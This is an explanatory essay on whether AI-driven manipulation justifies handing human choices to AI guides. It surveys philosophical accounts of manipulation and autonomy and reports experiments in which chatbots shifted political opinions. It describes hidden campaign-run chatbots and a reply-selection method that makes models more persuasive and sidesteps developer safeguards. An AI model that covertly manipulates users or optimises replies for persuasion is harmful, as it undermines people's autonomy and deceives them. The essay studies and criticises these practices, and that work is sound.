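# AI-driven mass manipulation, human helplessness, and the proposal to let AI guide human choices

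## What is the argument from manipulation to AI guidance?

The argument from manipulation to AI guidance joins two claims. The first is that AI lets propagandists, advertisers and the owners of social platforms steer people so well that ordinary people can no longer run their own lives. The second is that people should therefore let AI guide their choices, or make the choices for them. Either claim can be true without the other. AI systems could prove very good at manipulating people but very bad at guiding them, in which case handing over decisions would make matters worse. And if AI systems prove useful as guides, people might want their help even if the systems are weak at manipulation.

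Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Persuasion is a wider term for any change that communication causes in what someone believes or does, including a change for good reasons. AI guidance is any arrangement in which an AI system shapes a person's choice for that person's benefit, from giving advice to making a binding decision.

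At least 700 million people already use the leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth.

### A voter, a chatbot and a feed

A voter might be undecided about a proposed rise in fuel tax three weeks before a national election. She asks a chatbot about it, not knowing that a campaign group runs the chatbot and has set it up to favour the tax. It answers each of her objections politely and at length. She also scrolls through a social platform that puts the clips most likely to hold her attention first, and angry clips about fuel prices hold it well. Then a company offers her an assistant with access to her messages, spending and past opinions. It will tell her how to vote, or fill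 in her postal ballot for her to sign. The company argues that other people are already using software to decide for her, so she needs software of her own.

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM). Developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, then train it further to give useful replies. This training doesn't guarantee that the replies are true or fair, and whoever runs the chatbot can add standing instructions that the user never sees. Unlike a leaflet, which makes the same case to everybody, the chatbot can answer this voter's own worry about the cost of driving to work.

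A feed algorithm is software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees on a social platform. It typically estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch or reply to each available post, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The algorithm writes none of the posts itself, so it influences people through exposure, which is whether they see a message and for how long.

Researchers measure a message's persuasive effect as the average difference in attitude between people who received it and a comparison group, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose they randomly assign people to discuss either the fuel tax or cooking with the campaign's chatbot. Afterwards, support for the tax averages 54 in the first group and 50 in the second, so the effect is 4 points. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 4 points or if one person in ten moved by 40. If only one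 voter in twenty opens the chatbot, average support across the electorate rises by just 0.2 points. And a voter whose support rises from 50 to 54 may still vote the same way.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the reasoning behind the company's offer runs like this:

1. AI can shift most people's beliefs, at scale.
2. People cannot notice this influence, resist it or recover from it.
3. So their choices are no longer their own.
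4. An AI guide would choose better for them than they choose for themselves.
5. People can obtain such a guide and keep it trustworthy.

Therefore people should hand their decisions to it.

Testing whether AI can shift most people's beliefs requires experiments with comparison groups, and studies of real campaigns and platforms that show how many people see the messages outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content that people write. This falls well short of establishing premise 1, because AI's effect on the public would still depend on how much human writers can sway people and how many people read the AI's content. Premise 2 needs different experiments, on what people do when someone warns them, argues back or gives them time.

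Experiments alone cannot settle whether a choice is still a person's own. That is a question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values, and philosophers give different accounts of it. A voter could keep all her agency, her ability to act effectively on her aims, even if a campaign's software gave her the aim of voting a certain way. She would still register, queue and cast the ballot she meant to cast. But someone else's arguments can also change her mind without reducing her autonomy, as a good teacher's arguments do.

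The natural evidence for premise 4 is a comparison of AI systems and people making the same decisions. Such comparisons work best when the right answer can be checked, as when a later test confirms or refutes a diagnosis, but there is no such check for a vote. The guide would have to choose better than the voter by her own values, which it would have to infer from a record of her opinions. If the first three premises are true, manipulators have already influenced the opinions in that record. The stronger the case that her choices are not her own, the harder it is to say what a guide acting on her behalf should aim for.

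Whether people can get a trustworthy guide and keep it trustworthy is partly a question of engineering and partly one of business and law. The evidence includes how often AI systems err, how far they flatter users at the cost of accuracy (known as sycophancy), who owns the guide, and what stops the owner from altering it once many people rely on it. Premise 2 also casts doubt on whether people can get such a guide, because those who cannot notice manipulation are badly placed to tell an honest guide from a dishonest one.

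Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because they think people are entitled to make their own mistakes or that stopping the manipulators would be easier than handing voters' decisions to AI. The argument therefore depends on the further assumption that handing over decisions is permissible and better than the other remedies.

The number of premises matters too. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33%. A low figure would weaken the argument from manipulation but not the general case for AI guidance, since the voter may want a good adviser simply because tax policy is complicated. A more modest argument is that AI sways some people, who often fail to notice, so a second opinion from a decent AI adviser would be worth having. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't give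 anyone a reason to sign a ballot that software has filled in.

### What helplessness would mean

Premise 2 is that people are helpless against manipulation, meaning they cannot notice, resist or recover from it. Being influenced does not by itself make someone helpless. Noticing, resisting and recovering are separate abilities, and a person may have only some of them.

The voter may notice that a machine wrote the reply without noticing that somebody designed it to bypass her judgement, or the reverse. For example, she may know that she is talking to a chatbot but not that a campaign wrote its instructions.

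Resisting a manipulative message means being able to reject it after encountering it. A person can do this without noticing the manipulation, since firm opinions and boredom with politics both protect people. A fair test compares people in ordinary conditions with people who have a warning, an opposing argument or time to check, because someone who is persuaded late at night might resist the next morning with a newspaper to consult.

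She *recovers* if a correction, a talk with a friend or a few weeks' distance undoes the effect. A false belief that fades within a month does little lasting harm to her judgement, but if she votes in the first week, she recovers too late for that vote.

A person is fully helpless only if she fails all three tests. If she passes even one, she still has some way to protect herself. Someone who notices the pull of an app but cannot resist it, for example, can still delete the app or ask her sister to. Reporters, rival campaigns and courts also help people recover by exposing tricks that no voter would have caught alone, so an experiment in which isolated individuals fail does not show that a public would.

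### Influence, tipped elections and self-government

People alarmed about AI and politics often conflate three claims: that AI influences individuals, that it tips elections, and that people lose self-government. Each claim needs different evidence. If a million voters would have split 501,000 to 499,000, 1,001 of them changing sides would reverse the result, though the other 998,999 may have voted just as they intended. Bad weather on polling day can also reverse a close result by keeping people at home, and people don't consider that a loss of self-government.

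Strong influence can also leave an election result unchanged. If both campaigns run equally good chatbots, many voters may switch sides while the totals stay the same. And a people could lose self-government without any change in results, for instance if most of them stopped forming views and repeated whatever suggestions appeared on their phones.

The argument for AI guidance depends on the claim that people are incapable of governing themselves. Proof that a chatbot had changed the result of an election would be serious and a reason to improve election law, but it would not show that the voters were incapable of choosing.

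### Where the fear comes from

Both halves of the argument, that people are easy to manipulate and that an expert should guide them, are much older than computers. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose owner is strong but short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors coax or drug him to get hold of the helm, and they jeer at the one man who can steer by the stars. Plato's answer was to let the wise rule, as the expert pilot should steer the ship. The modern argument puts AI in the pilot's place.

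The American journalist Walter Lippmann restated the problem for the age of mass newspapers, drawing on the First World War. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* recalls how the British government and press together built support for the war with astonishing lies, including one about "corpse factories". In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) argued that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to see, which he called pseudo-environments, and that those who supply the pictures can manufacture consent. He thought intuition, conscience and casual opinion were no basis for dealing with events beyond one's reach. He wanted a specialised class of experts to make the unseen facts intelligible to the people who had to decide, a role closer to advising than ruling. The Bulwark's essay admires his diagnosis but finds no workable solution in the book.

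Edward Bernays, one of the founders of public relations, shared much of the diagnosis but was optimistic about it. In *Propaganda* (1928), he argued that deliberately managing mass opinion was normal and even necessary in a democracy, and that professionals like himself should do it. In his scheme the manipulator and the guide are the same person, a problem that any later scheme for guiding the public has to address.

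Yuval Noah Harari, a widely read Israeli historian, attached these fears to AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, said that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans. He argued that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, then manipulate them, and "ultimately make decisions for us". The equation is a figure of speech with no measurements behind it. Taken literally, it gives a small product as long as any one factor is small, and today's chatbots work with words, without detailed biological knowledge of individual minds.

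Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*, a talk on his book of that title, had already given an electoral example, which he stressed was hypothetical. He supposed that Facebook could decide an American election by finding the 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and working out what to tell each of them. Pennsylvanians cast about six million votes in 2016, so the example is about tipping an election by persuading fewer than 2% of voters. It also assumes that some message would move each of those people, which is the hard part. Data may reveal who is undecided, but experiments are needed to find out whether such messages exist.

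In the same talk, Harari makes a claim close to premise 4. He says authority over human choices once came from God, later came from human feelings, and is now passing to data. He calls the creed of this shift dataism. In his view, people will let an imperfect algorithm tell them what to study, whom to date or whom to vote for, as long as it does better than the average human. They will come to trust it from experience, as drivers trust Google Maps. The comparison is too favorable to the algorithm, because a voter may never learn whether its advice was good, while a driver learns within the hour whether the route was.

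Harari describes this handover without recommending it. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, an interview about the book, he said "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good", and he thought there was a good chance that the algorithms' supreme authority would be a myth that people believed anyway. He told the 2017 audience that he was offering possibilities, not forecasts, and Thornhill (2016), in *Planet of the apps*, found the same caution in the book. The blog post *What If We Let AI Vote?* quotes the remark in *Homo Deus* that elections, parties and parliaments "might become obsolete", but Harari's reason there is the growing volume and speed of data, not manipulation.

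At Davos, Harari went further and treated reliance on AI as a danger in itself. He warned that even if the world prevents digital dictatorships, people are likely to lose control over their lives as algorithms make more decisions for them, and to lose the ability to understand those decisions. He allowed that the power to hack humans could serve good purposes, such as better health care. But in his view, handing choices to AI, which the company in the example sells as protection, is another way for people to lose control over their lives.

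The measures Harari recommends leave voters in charge. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, feared that democratic politics would become an "emotional puppet show" once somebody could manipulate feelings reliably, cheaply and at scale. He called for regulating the ownership of data, keeping data out of too few hands, and spending as much money and time on developing human consciousness as on improving AI. At Davos he also called for global rules. Harari (2024), in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, would welcome AI systems into many human conversations if they identify themselves, and would ban bots that pretend to be human. According to Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari's book *Nexus*, from the same year, contrasts the self-correction of democracies with totalitarian systems. Harari may be too hopeful about such measures, but anyone who argues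 from his fears to AI guidance has to explain why they would fail and why a guide built from the same technology would not.

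## When does influence become manipulation, and what does it do to autonomy?

Premise 3 of the argument for AI guidance is that people manipulated by AI no longer make their own choices. Whether this follows from the first two premises depends on what manipulation is and what makes a choice someone's own, and philosophers disagree about both.

Philosophers mostly agree about two other kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers reasons that a person can inspect and reject, while coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, as a mugger with a gun does. Manipulation differs from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. Some of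 these trick people and others pressure them, so a definition based on trickery tends to leave out the tactics that rely on pressure.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decisions. The person is unaware of the influence or misunderstands it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as insecurity or a habit of following the crowd, and are likely to succeed more often if they tailor their approach to one person, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes the exploitation of weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation.

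The clearest example is a leaked Facebook document that, as an Australian newspaper reported in 2017, described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting. If it had, a girl who saw a beauty advert an hour after a miserable post would not have known why it appeared then.

The definition also covers manipulation that uses true information. Susser and colleagues imagine a man who plans to spend the evening drinking martinis, though he agrees he shouldn't drink and worries about his weight. His friends quietly post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he decides not to drink. On the hidden-influence account, the friends have manipulated him, because their plan shaped his decision without his knowledge, though many people would consider what they did tactful.

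Open guilt trips are harder for this account to explain. *(Online) Manipulation* repeats the philosopher Anne Barnhill's story about a father who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels the trip, although his purpose was never a secret. In another example, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a worker drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He wants her to relapse and lose a promotion to him, and he doesn't hide it.

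Susser and colleagues reply that such people are not victims of manipulation. If they cannot resist, the other person has coerced them, and if they can resist but don't, they have acted on bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition but fits the alcoholic's case poorly. The drinking colleague threatens nobody, so "coercion" is a strange word for what he does. And saying that the alcoholic acted on bad reasons leaves out the colleague's part in spending weeks making those reasons tempting.

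Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to introduce the idea of nudges (changes in how options appear that alter choices without removing any), raised a different difficulty in an earlier book. He asked how much people must be told about an influence before it stops being hidden. Must a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to drive smokers to drink. By the same standard, a chatbot's influence on a voter isn't hidden just because she doesn't understand neural networks. But she will probably assume that a chatbot answering questions about fuel tax isn't working for one side, and a campaign that relies on this assumption is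 hiding its influence.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's own account, which he first published in 1996 and summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not include secrecy in the definition of manipulation. He argued that each kind of mental state has an ideal. A belief should be true, attention should be on what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion.

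An open guilt trip can count as manipulation if the guilt is excessive, but philosophers disagree about whose standard determines what is excessive. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own standard. In Barnhill's example, a father sincerely thinks that his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty, so by Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which he probably is. The disagreement matters for AI because a language model can produce a false statement that neither its developer nor its operator believes to be false.

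Nagging is a hard case for Noggle's original account, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times gives his parents no false belief or misplaced emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle widens the account to treat manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake. This fits a parent who gives in and immediately regrets it, but it fits less well when a parent calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

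### Sound reasoning and indifference

Gorin argues that a person can be manipulated even when her reasoning is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. He is objecting to the accounts so far, in which the victim misses a fact about who is influencing her, forms a faulty belief or feeling, or acts against her better judgement.

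Suppose the campaign's chatbot tells the voter, truthfully, that the fuel tax will pay for a bus route past her house. She wants the bus, the argument is good, and she changes her mind. The campaign chose the argument because tests showed it persuades people in her postcode, and would have used a false one just as readily if it had tested better. The voter reasoned well from a true premise, but she was lucky that the argument that tested best was true.

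If Gorin is right, finding out whether the voter was manipulated requires examining both her beliefs and how the campaign chose what to tell her. His view may count too much as manipulation, since trial lawyers choose arguments in much the same way and few people think that every closing speech manipulates the jury. The difference may be that jurors know a lawyer's job is to argue for one side, and they also hear from the other.

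Michael Klenk also defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. In his view, a manipulator uses whatever method will have the desired effect, without regard to whether it reveals to the other person any reason to think, feel or act that way. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he drops the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls his account the indifference view.

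The indifference view works well for fake news. People often share a false story to show which group they belong to. They are indifferent to whether the story gives anyone a reason to believe or do anything, though they may not be trying to deceive anyone. A job applicant who buys a suit for his interview is a harder case for the view. He wants to make an impression and doesn't care that his clothes on one day reveal very little about how he will look or work on any other, yet it would be odd to call him a manipulator.

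### Disrespect for deliberation

In the book chapter *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) says that manipulation has no single definition. He thinks many cases are influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who chooses the first wording to get consent is exploiting a quirk in how people react to numbers, instead of giving both figures and discussing them. A nutrition label also affects what people choose, but it does so by giving them information to consider.

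Sunstein's account works less well when manipulation seems justified. In his earlier book, he called influence manipulative if it does not *sufficiently* engage a person's capacity for reflection, and he allowed that police might be justified in secretly manipulating a kidnapper to save the victim. Susser and colleagues point out that if the police did nothing wrong, they presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should have, which seems sufficient. By Sunstein's definition, they therefore did not manipulate him, although they obviously did. The newer wording raises the same question, because how much respect the police owe a kidnapper's powers of deliberation is itself a moral matter.

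This may not trouble Sunstein much. He wants a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he thinks an approximate definition is enough for that. He is probably right, since courts manage with rough definitions of negligence, but an approximate definition settles few of the hard cases about AI.

### What makes a choice one's own

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first, which is Kantian, is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. But failing to respect someone's autonomy is different from taking it away, just as failing to respect someone's property is different from stealing it.

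The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has little to do with autonomy, because a manipulator normally leaves the choice with his target and relies on her to make it. Buss adds that an autonomous person would have no reason to reject every kind of manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that false beliefs make people worse at reaching their own goals, which is a loss of autonomy of a sort. Being less able to reach one's goals looks more like a loss of agency, however.

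Manipulation can even support autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. An honest approach might have been better, but it is hard to say that he reduced her autonomy. So premise 3 requires not only proof that manipulation has taken place, but also an account of autonomy according to which the manipulation in question destroys it.

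On procedural theories, a choice is a person's own if it comes from motives that she endorses, or would endorse if she reflected on them. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version in 1971. An addict who wants to be free of his desire for a drug but takes it anyway acts on a desire that he does not identify with. Gerald Dworkin added that the person's reflection must be free of manipulation and deception, a condition he called procedural independence. On John Christman's theory, a desire is not a person's own if she would disown it on learning how she came to have it.

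Theories of independence also require that a person not be subject to someone else's will. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, described an autonomous person as "part author of his own life", a phrase that Susser and colleagues borrow. Such a person needs a decent range of options and freedom from coercion and manipulation, which both subject one person's will to another's. Raz wrote that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

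Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, apply a theory of this kind to algorithms. They keep the procedural requirement that a person is competent and her values are authentic, and add that her social circumstances must support her. They argue that freedom also requires that nobody dominates her. They imagine a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her vote, but she is still not free because he could have refused.

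### Endorsing what someone else planted

Suppose the campaign's chatbot talks to the voter every evening for a year. It rarely mentions tax, but it steers each conversation so that she comes to see driving as a way of robbing the next generation. By election day she firmly believes this, can defend the belief and is glad to have it, and she votes for the fuel tax.

For Frankfurt, the vote is her own because she wholeheartedly endorses the motives she acts on, wherever they came from. This view has the merit of taking her at her word. But the year of conversation may have produced both the belief and her approval of it, in which case her approval is weak evidence that the belief is her own.

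Dworkin can say that the vote is not hers if the chatbot manipulated the reflection behind it. But applying his test requires agreement on what manipulation is, and the definitions above differ. Defining manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy would not help, because the reasoning would then be circular.

A reporter could carry out Christman's test by showing the voter the chatbot's hidden instructions. If she is horrified and drops the belief, it was never really hers, but if she thinks for a week and decides that the arguments were good, it has become hers. A sufficiently thorough manipulator could also plant her approval of the arguments. Philosophers of free will discuss such "global" manipulation, in which somebody reprograms all or most of a person's mind, but ordinary tactics change much less. A year of slanted conversation would leave the voter with most of her other values,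 which she could use to judge the belief.

On Raz's theory, planting the belief was wrong in itself because the campaign subjected her will to its own, whatever she now thinks of the belief. It is less clear how long the damage to her autonomy lasts. If the campaign goes bankrupt and she spends the next ten years testing the belief against other people's arguments, it would be strange to say she is still under its control.

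Rubel and colleagues imagine a case with no single manipulator, in which a woman is raised in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict information and fix social roles by gender. As an adult she acts on her values, nobody stops her from leaving, and she may have the money to go. They argue that she still lacks freedom in an important sense, because her upbringing limited her ability to develop values. They call this a shortfall in her "quality of agency", a phrase they take from Christman.

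Under independence theories, a person can therefore lose autonomy even if she would deny it, which makes these theories both useful and dangerous. Parents plant beliefs too, and Susser and colleagues say that a person whom nobody has influenced is a fiction. Rubel and colleagues warn that their imaginary example does not justify any conclusion about the authenticity of real people's values. A company that sells AI guidance would be tempted to ignore this warning and treat any vote it thought foolish as proof that somebody had planted the voter's beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggested that they call certain sales practices manipulative because they cannot imagine anyone making those purchases for sensible reasons.

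### A flood of claims

Suppose the campaign tells its chatbot to win the voter over, and in ten minutes the chatbot gives her forty factual claims, six of them false. She could not check them at that speed. If the campaign knowingly supplied the six falsehoods, this is manipulation on every account above. The campaign hides from her that the six claims are false, tries to make her believe claims it knows are false, ignores whether it is giving her real reasons, and leaves her no room to deliberate.

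The accounts disagree if the falsehoods are ordinary errors by the language model and the campaign asked only for persuasive answers. On the hidden-influence account, the errors are not manipulation because nobody meant to conceal them, although concealing who runs the chatbot still is. Noggle's 1996 version also excludes the errors, because nobody was trying to give the voter a belief they thought was false. On Klenk's account, the campaign still manipulates her because it used whatever worked. Sunstein's formula probably also counts this as manipulation, since there are too many claims for her to deliberate about.

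Rubel and colleagues would class the flood as a "deliberative challenge", which strategically exploits the limits on human thought. The flood damages her autonomy while it lasts. But she may recover it if she spends the next morning checking the claims against a reliable source, and if she still favours the tax after discarding the six errors, her opinion is as much her own as most people's.

### A feed without a persuader

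The angry clips reach the voter only because the feed algorithm tries out different content and keeps whatever makes people stay longer. Nobody at the platform wants to change her mind about fuel tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a system could select influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them.

By Susser and colleagues' definition, it does not manipulate her politically, because manipulation requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden. The company may be manipulating her into scrolling for longer, if it hides how it does so, but the change in her politics is a side effect. They would not call every trick manipulation, either. Uber lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, and they judged this not obviously manipulative because drivers could see what was happening. A platform that openly plays the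 next clip is doing much the same.

Noggle's 1996 definition also requires an attempt, so it excludes a system without intentions. Under Klenk's definition, an algorithm can manipulate her even if nobody intends it to. It is enough that the algorithm picks clips purely for their effect, without regard to whether they show her any reason to be angry. Sunstein's formula doesn't mention intention, so on a plain reading it could cover the feed as well.

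If influence can be manipulative without intention, just because it is indifferent to reasons, then a thunderstorm that changes someone's mood would wrongly count as manipulation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a philosophy blog post, avoids this problem by limiting its discussion to non-accidental influence. The storm affects a person's mood by accident, while a video feed holds her attention because its makers built it to find clips that would. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care. Blaming the designers has the practical advantage of identifying people who can change the system.

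Sunstein's *Manipulation* begins with an experiment that shows how much can depend on intention. For a week in 2012, Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether the emotions they expressed would change. The researchers intended a hidden influence, so on the hidden-influence account the feed could have been manipulative during that week only, even though users would have noticed no difference.

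The feed can reduce a person's autonomy whether or not it manipulates her. Rubel and colleagues describe the writer Nir Eyal's four-step method for keeping users engaged: catch the user's attention with a notification, get her to act on it, reward her unpredictably, then have her invest something that will bring her back. They argue that such conditioning creates an artificial dependency and makes her choices less authentic. Their point about domination also applies to the feed. If the platform's owner could tilt it towards one party without asking anybody, its users resemble the woman who needs her husband's permission to vote. They are less free even if the owner never does it, and measuring the feed's persuasive effect would not detect that loss.

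### An openly partisan bot

Now suppose a chatbot first tells the voter who pays for it and that its purpose is to persuade her to support the tax. It then gives her accurate evidence with sources, and she reads some of them. Her support rises from 20 points to 80.

This bot hides nothing and gives her plenty to deliberate about, and her new beliefs are true. This might be manipulation only on Klenk's and Gorin's views, because those depend on how the bot chooses its evidence. If it picks facts solely because they will persuade her and leaves out the best evidence on the other side, it may still be manipulating her, even though the facts are true. But she knows the bot is partisan, and she can ask the other side's bot what it left out.

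Under procedural theories, her new opinion is her own if she would stand by it knowing how she came to hold it, and she already knows. Under independence theories, she remains autonomous because nobody has subjected her will to their own. If her old opinion rested on a rumour, the change may have made her more autonomous. A secretly sponsored chatbot that moved her opinion by 2 points would have compromised her autonomy more than this one did by moving it 60.

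Even a large change of opinion therefore cannot by itself show that people have lost their autonomy. An experiment that finds a big persuasive effect supports premise 1. To support premise 3 as well, researchers would have to find out what participants knew about the source, how many of the claims were true, and whether participants kept their new opinions after being told how they had formed them.

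## How far can AI change minds in controlled experiments?

Premise 1 of the argument for AI guidance is that AI can shift most people's beliefs at scale. The main experiments on this from 2025 and 2026 had well over 100,000 participants in total and found effects that are large by the standards of political persuasion.

Most of these experiments follow the same design as the fuel-tax example. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or to a comparison group, which often chats with an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling. Participants usually rate a political statement before and after the conversation.

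### Training, prompts, size and personal data

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom over 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side.

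Conversations with AI were more persuasive than single AI-written messages. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the *Science* experiments had far more participants and could better detect a difference of 3 points.

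Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. Developers' changes after that training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers would expect a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from making today's leading models a hundred times larger.

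Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations added no detectable benefit. With the reply-picking method, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded at least as well as the older version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need a large AI company's help and its safeguards wouldn't stop the campaign.

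The instructions given to the AI also made a difference. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic questions and listening, did worse than that basic instruction.

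Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Some chatbots knew the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also knew details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. Harari's fear that a company could work out what to tell each undecided voter depends on personalisation being powerful, but it was one of the weakest factors in these experiments. A system with years of somebody's private messages might do better, though this study didn't include one.

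The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training, instructions and personal data would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Voters choosing a candidate

Many people have never thought hard about most of the 707 policy issues, so their opinions on them may be easy to move. Changing their minds about a presidential candidate is a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tried this before the 2024 American election and around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

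The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, which also published the study. That is well below the effects on policy issues but more than political advertising usually achieves. A realistic estimate of advertising's effect on vote choice is under one percentage point. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reported that the chatbots moved people towards the candidate they liked less in all three countries.

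The same team also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double figures. The difference may be because people are easier to persuade on subjects they know little about. By late 2024, an American voter had heard a great deal about Trump but might never have heard an argument about psilocybin.

About a third of the effect remained a month later, which for the presidential race is a shift of 1 point or less. Participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so this experiment resembles the openly partisan bot more than the secretly sponsored one. A hidden campaign might work better because people aren't on guard, or worse because they haven't agreed to listen.

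### Against advertisements and expert persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign material. They measured the share of people who supported a policy instead of an average rating, so their results aren't directly comparable with those above. A 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the human message. However, the researchers took the human figure from an earlier study and adjusted it, because a technical fault had replaced their video with a blank page.

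In both experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The comparison with video is fair for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it is a poor test of persuasive skill because a chatbot that gets seven turns and 600 words has more time to make its case than an advertisement does.

The fairest way to compare the persuasive skill of AI and people is to give both the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants discussed one of ten British policies with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a three-week persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters,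 four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of the online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
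| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

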